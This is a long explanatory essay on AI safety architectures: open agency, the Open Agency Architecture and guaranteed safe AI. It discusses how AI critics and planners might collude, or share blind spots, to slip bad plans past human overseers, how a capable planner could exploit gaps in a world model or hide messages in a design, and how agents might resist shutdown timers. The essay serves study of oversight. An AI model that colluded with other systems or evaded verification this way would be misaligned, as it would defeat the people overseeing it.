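Other writers returned to the older meaning of "open agency". *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (November 2023) proposes separate services for fields such as virology, rocketry and macroeconomics, connected by language models with little specialised knowledge. Regulators would approve each service, and its developers would remove dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance. Antitrust agencies would make sure independent organisations developed the services.

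This would give regulators more to control than Drexler's roles do, because it limits each model's knowledge as well as its permitted actions. But it also brings back the problem that roles were meant to solve. The best connecting models are likely to be general ones that already have substantial knowledge of virology, and a developer who ignores the restrictions can offer a more convenient product.

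In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar arrangement by a different argument. He opposes building superintelligence but sees great value in less powerful AI. Developers could combine AI components with traditional software in systems that people can monitor and understand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also cited the open agency model, in three essays published between October 2024 and August 2025. In one of them, he considers whether AI systems could safely do alignment research, a use that Drexler considers especially important.

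The pattern also appears in writing about productivity. *AI & Humans*, an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, applies the old management idea of delegation to teams of AI agents. An organisation can add AI workers instantly, but it still has to find each one useful work that complements what the others are doing. A planning model has to solve the same problem when it divides up a job.

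In the January 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that agency architectures can use superintelligent systems in every role. This is much more ambitious than his 2023 starting point, that people could get useful work from systems that usually do roughly what they intend. He compares the arrangement to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything. He says the problem of correcting the system doesn't arise, because sensible plans include ways to revise them.

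The comparison with a space programme is limited because people who choose among plans from superintelligent systems may be far less able than any of their advisers. The programme's managers didn't understand every component, but they were about as intelligent as the engineers who did, and could question them or hire others to check their work. A plan from a superintelligent system may include a procedure for revision, but people still have to recognise when to use it.

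*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists questions that Drexler's recent writing mostly leaves open, including when people would want agents anyway and when misaligned components would still be dangerous in an agency architecture. The second question matters more as the systems improve, because the people in charge can check less of the work themselves. They then depend on at least one critic being able and willing to expose a bad plan, even if the other systems cooperate to hide it.

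## Whether the separate systems would collude

A critic in an open agency might stay silent about a bad plan because it is colluding with the planner, meaning that the two are cooperating towards an end their operators did not intend. It might also stay silent without colluding, if the two share a blind spot that keeps the critic from noticing the problem.

Many AI safety researchers dismissed designs with several AI systems because they assumed that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. Drexler argued against this assumption in section 20 of the 2019 report and again in an online post in November 2022. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that this was the idea Minsky had urged him to publish.

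### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many systems with different training and opposed tasks, especially if they communicate only through narrow channels, keep no memory between jobs and know little about their wider situation. Drexler points out that engineers would want most of these obstacles anyway. Several different planners produce better proposals than one, and critics are more useful if their task is to find faults. Sparse connections between components prevent unwanted dependencies, and fixed models that start each job afresh give stable results.

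Adding more critics helps most when a conspiracy can succeed only if all of them keep quiet. Suppose a harmful plan needs the silence of ten critics, each of whom would keep quiet 80 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, all ten keep quiet only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10), and at least one exposes the plan the other 89 per cent.

People still have to tell an honest report from a mistaken one. If each of the ten critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, about 40 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. Overseers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore objections.

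### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that the critics' decisions would be independent. If twenty systems are much more intelligent than people, and all of them would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he thinks it is hubris to expect people to make them betray each other. The systems would need to find only one route to an agreement that people had failed to block.

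The systems might not need to exchange messages to collude. Each could work out how the others probably think, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, describes an AI that designs molecular machinery and secretly wants to make staples, and another that checks the design and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer doesn't have to know what the checker wants. It can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, and a sufficiently intelligent checker can verify the commitment. Or the designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that the checker can see would divide the universe between them. People can't join such a bargain because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

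*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the systems can verify each other's commitments. It compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they also meet more often and understand each other better. They have many chances to improve on the tribe's offer before the tribe can make another.

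Yudkowsky also thought the checks were dangerous, because systems that try to catch each other lying have to think about minds and deception. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds.

### Drexler's demand for explicit assumptions

Drexler claims that *some* arrangements of superintelligent systems would not collude, so an example of one that would collude doesn't refute him. He told Yudkowsky that a critic would need "something like a theorem" to dismiss the whole approach. Yudkowsky agreed that a set of superintelligences that didn't collude could exist in principle, but he doubted that developers could produce one with current training methods before the world ended.

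Another researcher, Adam Jermyn, objected that people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know how likely collusion is, not just whether it is inevitable. He thought copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler answered that designers should sometimes treat all the copies as a single source of information, and that some restrictions work even on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate a lie that depends on new information, and without a shared clock they can't easily synchronize their actions. Overseers can also restart a saved copy many times with different evidence and look for inconsistencies.

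Drexler's logic is right, but it doesn't help a designer much, because someone who builds an agency has to know that their particular arrangement is safe.

The demand for explicit assumptions came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who analysed the problem in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). In his example, two agents each have a daily chance to steal a cookie worth 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, it gains 1 point and the thief loses 2, so it seems that neither agent would ever steal.

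But suppose each agent tolerates the other's thefts for as long as the other does the same. Each then gets 1 point a day. An agent that steals and stops the other from stealing gets 2 points that day but nothing afterwards, because the truce is over. If the chance of another day is always *p*, the truce is worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) points, which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one half. Drexler's condition that systems make a single decision and keep no history rules out this kind of truce. But Christiano lists other ways to reach a truce, such as binding commitments, hidden signals and simulations of the other agent.

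He still doubted that collusion was inevitable, because developers usually train a neural network by adjusting it towards whatever output would have scored better on the current example. Stopping the thief scores 1 point more on that example, so training favours it even if tolerating the theft would have led to higher scores later. This argument is much weaker if developers reward a system for the long-run results of its actions, which is a natural way to train an agent for long jobs.

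### Whether the systems' interests are opposed

A critic that gains exactly what the planner loses has no reason to make a deal with it. Readers of Drexler's 2022 post disagreed about whether AI systems with different goals would have such directly opposed interests. One argued that agents that aim to rebuild the universe in different ways are in a zero-sum contest, so any alliance between them would be temporary.

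Others replied that even a temporary alliance could be fatal to people. Suppose control of the universe is worth 1 to each of two systems and anything else is worth 0. If people switch both systems off, each gets 0. If the systems get rid of the people and toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5. Although they want the same prize, they have a strong common interest in preventing people from switching them off. The coin toss would be worth the same as being switched off only if each system valued the other's victory at −1.

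Yudkowsky thought that only systems with exactly opposite goals might refuse to cooperate, and that nobody could train goals so precisely. The first reader replied that a goal is easy to reverse mathematically. That is true of a score, since developers can give the critic a point for every point the planner loses, but training might still leave both systems with other goals that they could pursue better together. Strict opposition is most realistic between systems that care only about their score on the current task, and those systems have little reason to collude anyway.

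The same reader pointed out that people could join an alliance too, particularly with an AI that partly shared their aims. This is possible, but people would have to be useful allies and negotiate quickly enough to matter.

### Dalrymple's middle position

David Dalrymple found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles. He sided with Yudkowsky about unconstrained contests between two systems, such as AI safety via debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He expected the probability of collusion in such contests to approach 1 as the debaters became superintelligent. This distinction seems reasonable, because two debaters that are copies of one model and see each other's arguments meet hardly any of Drexler's conditions.

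Dalrymple also uses algorithms, such as branch-and-bound, in which AI affects how quickly an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. Suppose a program has to find the shortest route through 50 towns. It divides the possible routes into groups and, for each group, calculates a length that no route in it can beat. Once it has found a 900-kilometre route, it can discard every group whose limit is 900 kilometres or more.

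An AI system can suggest which group to search first. A good suggestion leads to a short route early, which lets the program discard more groups, while a bad one might leave it with a 1,200-kilometre route for hours. But if the program finishes, it returns the shortest route either way, because only the calculated limits can rule a group out.

AI systems in this role can conspire only through a very narrow channel. They could still delay answers, or influence which of two equally short routes the program finds first. The method also requires an exact statement of the problem, as formal checking does.

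### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Reviewers can fail together without colluding, even if they share only some of their blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws, and half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three miss the 10 per cent of flaws in that blind spot. Each also misses another 10 per cent of flaws independently of the others, but all three miss the same flaw this way only about 0.1 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of flaws therefore get past all three reviewers, compared with 0.8 per cent (0.2³) if all their misses were independent.

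Adding reviewers hardly helps if they share the blind spot. Ten such reviewers would still all miss 10 per cent of flaws, whereas ten independent reviewers would all miss only about one in ten million. Three copies of one foundation model might all miss close to 20 per cent if they receive the same material and instructions. The people in charge would see only that three reviewers had approved the plan.

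Statisticians express this dependence as a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. The correlation in the example is 0.44, so the three reviewers provide as much information as about 1.6 independent ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

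Correlations among real models are similar, even when the models come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would count as only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Item difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

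Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

An earlier study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

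This makes Drexler's condition of diversity harder to meet than he suggests, since critics from three leading companies provide far fewer than three independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues found a partial remedy in small open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent on their own. An agency might do better to recheck an answer when a small model objects than to count the objection as a vote.

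People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that 27 people had written separately for the same missile-defence decision, and found that the programs failed on the same test cases far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with 115 expected by chance.

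Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An open agency has the same weakness, because every planner and critic starts from the same written request. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed.

Shared errors may be a bigger problem in AI forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Planners and critics both have to predict what a plan will do, so a critic may agree with a planner's forecast because it makes the same error.

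### Coordination in games and markets

Language models can also coordinate without communicating. If two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, they often choose an obvious one such as 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family coordinated especially well. Restricting communication is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. However, longer reasoning didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

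Much of the evidence about collusion comes from simulated markets, where sellers can all profit if they keep prices high. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Fish and colleagues found that language-model sellers did this without any instruction to collude, partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against price cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, then varied the sellers, and several of their variations resemble Drexler's conditions:

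| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both planning for the long term | 22% |
| One planning for the long term, one for the short term | 10% |
| One with less market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Different aims, unequal information and different algorithms all weakened collusion, as Drexler would expect. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller raised prices, but adding a fourth and fifth lowered them. A planner and a critic with opposed tasks should find it harder to cooperate than these sellers, who all gain from high prices. However, none of these models could verify another's commitments in the way Yudkowsky describes.

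High prices also don't prove that anyone is colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and watched how its rival responded. A cartel survives only if its members punish such cuts. Of nine language-model sellers that had received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. High prices mostly came from fixed habits, such as choosing similar numbers whatever the currency unit. Designers may be able to break up a cartel by hiding the sellers' actions from each other, but this won't remove habits the systems already share.

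Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, which tests Christiano's argument about training. When training rewarded only immediate profit, the model priced close to the competitive level and almost ignored its rival's cuts. When training also rewarded later profit, in four of nine runs copies of the model kept prices high and matched each other's cuts, which made price cuts unprofitable. Developers who want independent critics therefore have a reason to score each judgement separately instead of rewarding critics for how a long project turns out.

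## The Open Agency Architecture: world models and safety specifications

David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture (OAA) relies less on critics, who may share a blind spot, than Drexler's open agency does. People and AI systems first describe, in a formal language, how the relevant part of the world behaves and which outcomes are unacceptable. Before anyone can use a plan, software must verify that the plan keeps the chance of those outcomes low enough.

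Dalrymple set out the design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted an AI powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else's AI might cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself, rather than an AI that people could trust with everything. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, call the plan crazy but add that the problem is "also crazy hard". They say Dalrymple took the name and many of the main ideas from Drexler, whose post on open agency appeared two months after Dalrymple's.

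### Learning, planning and acting

The design separates three jobs: planning, acting, and learning how the world works and what people want. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and searches ahead in it to plan its moves. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the jobs doesn't have to make a system weaker. But MuZero's model is a neural network that nobody can read, and the OAA needs a model that people understand.

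Suppose the town wants an AI system to run its new water plant. AI services called modellers would study the measurements and the scientific literature and write a formal model of the river, the filters and the pipes. Engineers would review the model much as programmers review code. Some modellers would look for any of the model's predictions that would astonish an engineer, since these may point to a mistake.

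Other services, called elicitors, would help residents and officials express what they want in the same formal language. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that meet every condition stated so far but that people would hate, such as a water plant meeting its safety conditions by supplying no water.

Version-control software would record every edit to the model and the conditions, who approved it, and where experts disagreed. If the engineers changed the model's definition of contaminated water, someone would have to update every condition that mentioned it.

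A planning system would then train policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by trial and error inside the model, while a simulator searched for ways each policy could go wrong. A bargaining program would calculate how well each policy served each group, and choose one where no alternative would serve any group better without serving another worse. For example, suppose a policy that favours the town scores 10 for residents and 2 for farmers downstream, one that splits the river evenly scores 6 for each, and a cautious one scores 5 for each. The program would reject the cautious policy because the even split is better for both groups. One common rule for choosing between the other two is to multiply each policy's scores and pick the higher result, which is the even split's 36 rather than the 20 for the policy that favours the town. Dalrymple doesn't commit to a particular rule.

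The stakeholders would read reports on what would happen with and without the chosen policy, then vote on whether to deploy it. This top-level policy would make the broad decisions and delegate tasks such as adjusting a pump to narrow policies with very short deadlines. Other systems would estimate the state of the plant from its sensors.

Much of this would fit into Drexler's 2019 report. Dalrymple calls the modellers and elicitors AI services, and the narrow policies have bounded tasks. Drexler also proposed a service that predicts what people would object to, which is close to an elicitor's job. The report has no equivalent of the shared formal model, the formal bargaining or the proof a policy needs before anyone uses it.

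Of the architecture's parts, the top-level policy looks least like a service. Kolly and Segerie say it can function almost like an AGI, and it writes the reward rules for training the narrow agents. It resembles the overseer that Richard Ngo feared might acquire its own goal. Dalrymple's main protection against that is the check before deployment, which works only if the model and the conditions are right.

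### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple listed four hypotheses on which the plan depends. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis holds that people, with help from AI, can build a model accurate enough to check the plan and understand it as scientists collectively understand existing science. It would be false if the only models that predicted well were neural networks that nobody could read, or if the readable models left so much uncertain that no useful policy could pass.

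Deontic sufficiency is the corresponding hypothesis about harm ("deontic" refers to what is required or forbidden). It holds that people can find an understandable list of conditions that a policy could feasibly meet and that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. In Dalrymple's analogy, as Kolly and Segerie report it, you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. One catastrophic outcome that met every condition would refute a particular list. If elicitors kept finding such outcomes however many conditions people added, that would be evidence against the hypothesis itself.

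The model-checking hypothesis is that software will be able to prove limits on how a trained policy behaves throughout the world model, and soon enough to matter. Dalrymple wanted limits on probabilities rather than certainty because, as he wrote in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), nobody will know enough about the world to rule out an unfortunate coincidence. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But a reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that checking was feasible even in principle, because a model of the real world contains too many possible situations and actions. The hypothesis fails if the methods still work only on simple environments when developers deploy dangerous systems.

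The last hypothesis, which Dalrymple was "pretty confident" about, is that developers can train a capable policy to work only until a deadline. Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that turns negative if an agent hasn't shut itself down by then. This gives the agent a shutdown timer instead of the shutdown button that MIRI had found so difficult, and it puts Drexler's bounded task into mathematical form. If agents tried to keep running after their reward had turned negative, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The length of the deadline also matters. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones, but Dalrymple's post allows the top-level policy some number of decades, which leaves it plenty of time to do harm.

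Dalrymple believed that if any of these hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for model checking, where failure would show up as a missing proof. It is much less plausible for scientific sufficiency, because a model that omits something important can pass every test people think to run.

### Judging a policy by the worst model

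Experts will often disagree about which model is right, and may have no good basis for giving each one a probability. In Kolly and Segerie's example, a standard formula describes the ordinary movements of share prices well, but nobody can say how likely an unprecedented crash is. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British government research programme that grew out of the OAA, argues more generally that some sets of possibilities have no natural way to assign probabilities to them. The ways someone might sabotage the water plant are probably one such set.

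Dalrymple's solution is to keep a whole set of probability models, which mathematicians call a credal set. Each model gives probabilities for what will happen, but nobody has to say how probable the models themselves are. If *M* is the set and ε is the highest acceptable risk, a policy passes only if

max over every *m* in *M* of P*ₘ*(harm | policy) < ε

In words, the risk has to stay below the limit even under the model in which the policy looks worst.

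Suppose three models of the river differ in how quickly heavy rain washes plant matter into it. Harm means that unsafe water reaches homes during the year, and the limit on its probability is 1 per cent.

| Policy | Risk with slow washing | Risk with moderate washing | Risk with fast washing | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |
| B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

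B passes and A fails. If the council treated the three models as equally likely and looked only at the average, both policies would pass. A is safer than B under two of the three models, but by choosing A the council would be betting that the fast-washing model was wrong.

Dalrymple's sets also contain every weighted mixture of their models. In the example, checking the three original models is still enough, because the risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the separate risks and can't exceed the highest of them. An equal mixture of slow and fast washing, for instance, gives A a risk of 1.05 per cent.

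Suppose farmers upstream start using a pesticide that none of the models includes, and B's real risk rises to 30 per cent. The calculation still gives 0.6 per cent, which follows correctly from the three models but doesn't measure the risk in a river that behaves like none of them. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that credal sets help with known unknowns but not with facts nobody has thought of.

The council can add more models to make the set more likely to include one close to the real river. But if it adds a model in which even the best policy has a 5 per cent risk, no policy passes.

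### Soares's summary

In a comment on Dalrymple's post, Nate Soares illustrated this part of the plan with the deliberately odd task of putting on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level but not at the molecular level. People would build a model that ranged from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and cautiously interpret it as a set of models. An untrusted AI would then search for a policy and a proof that, under every model in the set, the policy would very probably put the strawberries on the plate with no other large effect.

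The hope is that for any policy with a hidden harmful effect, at least one model in the set will reveal the harm, so the proof will fail. The models must also be probabilistic enough that an honest policy doesn't need to guard against extremely unlikely events, such as freak movements of molecules. Soares thought much of the work was finding sets with both properties.

He also pointed out that finding such a policy is nearly the same job as building and aligning a general AI, and that the AI doing the search tends to exploit any weakness in the theorem. Suppose 10,000 policies pass the check, including ten harmful ones that pass only because of a gap in the model. A policy picked at random would be harmful 0.1 per cent of the time. But if using the gap also raises a policy's score, a planner seeking the highest score will pick one of the ten. A model that is good enough for ordinary engineering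 may therefore not be good enough when a very capable system uses it to search for policies.

Soares told Dalrymple that if the idea worked, there should be a toy example of it working, and Dalrymple agreed. Kolly and Segerie suggested a simple version of the video game Super Mario based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of credal sets developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. About two years later, one of them found it very regrettable that nobody had built this version, and said the lack of prototypes was the main obstacle to recommending such designs to policymakers. A reader who had studied the theory with Kosoy replied that neither of them could work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.

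### From the OAA to guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others published a more general version of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the model. The OAA is one way to implement the framework, but a developer could adopt it without the OAA's credal sets, elicitors or bargaining program.

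The paper grades the options for each component. Its options for the world model run from the weakest assurance to the strongest:

1. There is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data.
2. A neural network simulates the world, but people can't interpret it.
3. A learned system generates models of cause and effect, and people test it against models they already trust.
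4. Human experts fully audit the models of cause and effect.
5. A proof shows that the models follow soundly from fundamental physical laws.
6. The specification has to hold in every possible world, so no particular model is needed.

The last option suits a program that sorts a list, because the result is either in order or not. It can't establish that a robot is safe near children, since that depends on how robots and children behave. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis therefore requires a model of the environment for any kind of physical safety, and aims for the third, fourth and fifth options.

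The options for the safety specification range from having none to having a complete and correct statement of everything people might want in every situation. Between these extremes are sets of test cases, networks trained on human judgements, written principles that an AI system interprets, and formal conditions that people can read. The OAA needs formal conditions, but they do not have to cover everything people want, because the OAA only has to exclude catastrophes and achieve a few limited goals.

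A strong choice for one component doesn't make up for a weak choice for another. If the specification is a neural network's prediction of what people would approve of, then even with a perfect model of physics, the guarantee is only that the network would predict approval.

### Whether a world model only moves the uncertainty

In 2026, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, put a natural objection to Dalrymple. If the proof that an AI's action is safe depends on a world model, Labenz argued, he can't rely on the proof without knowing whether the model is right. To him, this seemed only to move his uncertainty "from one place to another".

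In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple replied that people often mistake such a model for a simulator. The model has to support proofs of claims like "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent". A proof can establish this from general principles, without predicting any particular storm or forecasting the weather 15 years ahead.

The water plant shows how this can work. Suppose the pump that adds chlorine can deliver at most 2 kilograms an hour, and at least 400,000 litres of water flow past it in that time. Then the AI can't add more than 5 milligrams per litre, however badly it controls the pump. Nobody has to predict the river, the demand for water or the AI's decisions. But if a blocked pipe cuts the flow to 100,000 litres an hour, the AI could add up to 20 milligrams per litre.

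Labenz is therefore right that the uncertainty moves. The council now has to ask whether the flow can fall below 400,000 litres an hour, instead of whether an opaque network will behave well. An engineer can investigate that question, and a sensor can monitor the flow. This helps a lot when the remaining assumptions are few and easy to test, but much less when there are thousands.

Dalrymple expects the assumptions to be manageable because good scientific theories are simple, even though good engineering designs, such as computer chips, can be too complicated for anyone to understand. A superintelligent AI might produce an incomprehensible design and an incomprehensible proof, but the proof would rest on scientific statements that people could check. He imagines many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing these statements with help from AI. He says the statements would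 be barely comprehensible, and only to the scientific community as a whole.

This argument works best for infrastructure, where scientists already know the physics. Dalrymple's 2024 criteria for early applications reflect this by favouring problems where scientists broadly agree, detailed measurement is possible, and small disturbances don't swamp the result. The OAA's original aim of preventing a catastrophe caused by rogue AI is harder to model. Any plan to achieve it depends partly on how governments, companies and other AI systems react, and no theory of their behaviour is as simple or reliable as the theory of how water flows through a pipe.

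A defender in the online discussion of the 2024 paper answered that the world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, for the range of outputs the AI can produce. It doesn't have to predict everything as well as the AI does. This makes the task much smaller, since a model of chlorine levels can leave out the town's elections. But somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the pesticide in the earlier example was harmful because nobody had thought it mattered.

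Computers are part of the world too, so the model has to cover them. If it assumes the plant's computers are flawless, it leaves out the chance that someone breaks into them through a software fault. If it allows for unknown faults everywhere, few policies will pass unless the computers are formally verified. A reader of *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* asked whether such computers would be about as cheap as ordinary ones. If they aren't, Dalrymple's estimate that the whole model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider looks far too low. Another reviewer found that estimate very implausible anyway, and doubted that the approach could prove the safety of even a single robot factory.

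The auditors also have to understand the mathematics. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood her series of articles on infra-Bayesianism. Since then, AI has become much better at translating human reasoning into formal language, as the checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But much of what biologists and engineers know lacks the exact meaning that a mathematical theorem already has. People have to decide how to formalize it, and a proof checker can't verify that they have described the river correctly.

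Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis of the British programme, that as of May the programme was still developing a common language for many kinds of model, including differential equations, electronic circuits and credal sets. For some fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests checking whether models are consistent rather than whether they are correct. This is useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Dalrymple said in the interview that world modelling was on schedule to produce some useful tools by the end of 2027, but was still all theory.

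### Whether people can specify harm

People don't have a formal definition of what they want, so they need some informal way to decide whether a proposed one is good. Dalrymple argued in 2022 against using that informal judgement directly, because it is inconsistent, both between people and in the same person from one day to the next. He compared formal conditions to laws, which have reduced harm by drawing clear lines around things that are definitely bad, without describing everything that is good.

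Most of the lines Dalrymple had in mind were boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. An AI system that may not cross this boundary can't shoot or poison anyone, and the same rule would cover deaths from violence and pandemics. But Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that the OAA probably couldn't be used to prevent deaths from cancer, because treating cancer means crossing the boundary. He accepted this limitation because he wanted the OAA to prevent catastrophes while people worked on a better solution.

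Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes counting a harm against the AI only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. In an example with 1,000 equally likely versions of next year, someone falls ill from the water in 30 of them if the AI does nothing and in 12 if it acts. A 1 per cent limit on the total risk of illness would reject the AI, even though it cuts that risk from 3 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Under the thesis's rule, if ten of the 12 illnesses would have happened anyway, only the other two count against the AI, and the resulting risk of 0.2 per cent is within the limit.

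An AI that does nothing always passes this test, so people also have to specify what it should achieve. The comparison comes from the model, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Its meaning may also change over time. Once the town has dismissed its human operators, an AI that did nothing would leave the plant unattended, so even a careless AI might look good by comparison.

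The full list of conditions could also be very long. Dalrymple admitted that people struggle to evaluate formal statements of even a few hundred lines. He hoped that the right concepts would make the list surprisingly short, and noted that each of the billions of lines in Google's code had been reviewed by at least three people. Review on that scale is possible, but Google can also correct faults it finds when its software fails in use, whereas a condition meant to prevent an existential catastrophe has to be right the first time.

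People may also disagree about what the conditions should be. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. The bargaining program can't be used to settle this because it needs the weights as an input. Ammann's thesis still treats the question as open. It also points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people therefore most need to audit.

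By 2026 Dalrymple was considering much narrower specifications. One example was asking a superintelligent AI, sealed off from the world, to design a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would meet those requirements, and a hostile AI could choose one with a message hidden in its surface. The request would need perhaps 50 more criteria, such as the smoothest possible shape, to break ties until only one design was best. Dalrymple estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, and acknowledged that this was far less than unrestricted AI could offer. The town might specify a filter this way, but not the choice between a cheaper plant and one that needs less land.

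## Proving that a plan or product meets its specification

Once people have written a world model and a safety specification, the next step is to show that a particular plan, program or controller meets the specification. In guaranteed safe AI, a capable but untrusted AI searches for a solution and for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof, and people use the solution only if the proof passes.

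### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding one is hard because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. If a prover has two options at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences. Checking a given sequence only requires going through its 100 steps. *Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics. Its checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

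The search becomes much easier if the prover can guess a statement halfway to the goal, because two separate 50-step searches involve only about 2 × 10^15 sequences in total. Good mathematicians make such guesses from experience, and AI can learn to make them from existing proofs.

The AI's motives don't affect the check. A hostile AI can submit a false proof, but at least one step will break a rule, and the checker will find it. Colluding AI systems can't get a false proof past the checker either, so this step doesn't need the independent critics on which an open agency depends. People have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the solution or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. A fault in the checker, or in the computer that runs it, would still invalidate the guarantee, which is a good reason to keep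 the checker short.

### A certificate for a random walk

Many proofs about risk use a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the British Safeguarded AI programme lists several kinds.

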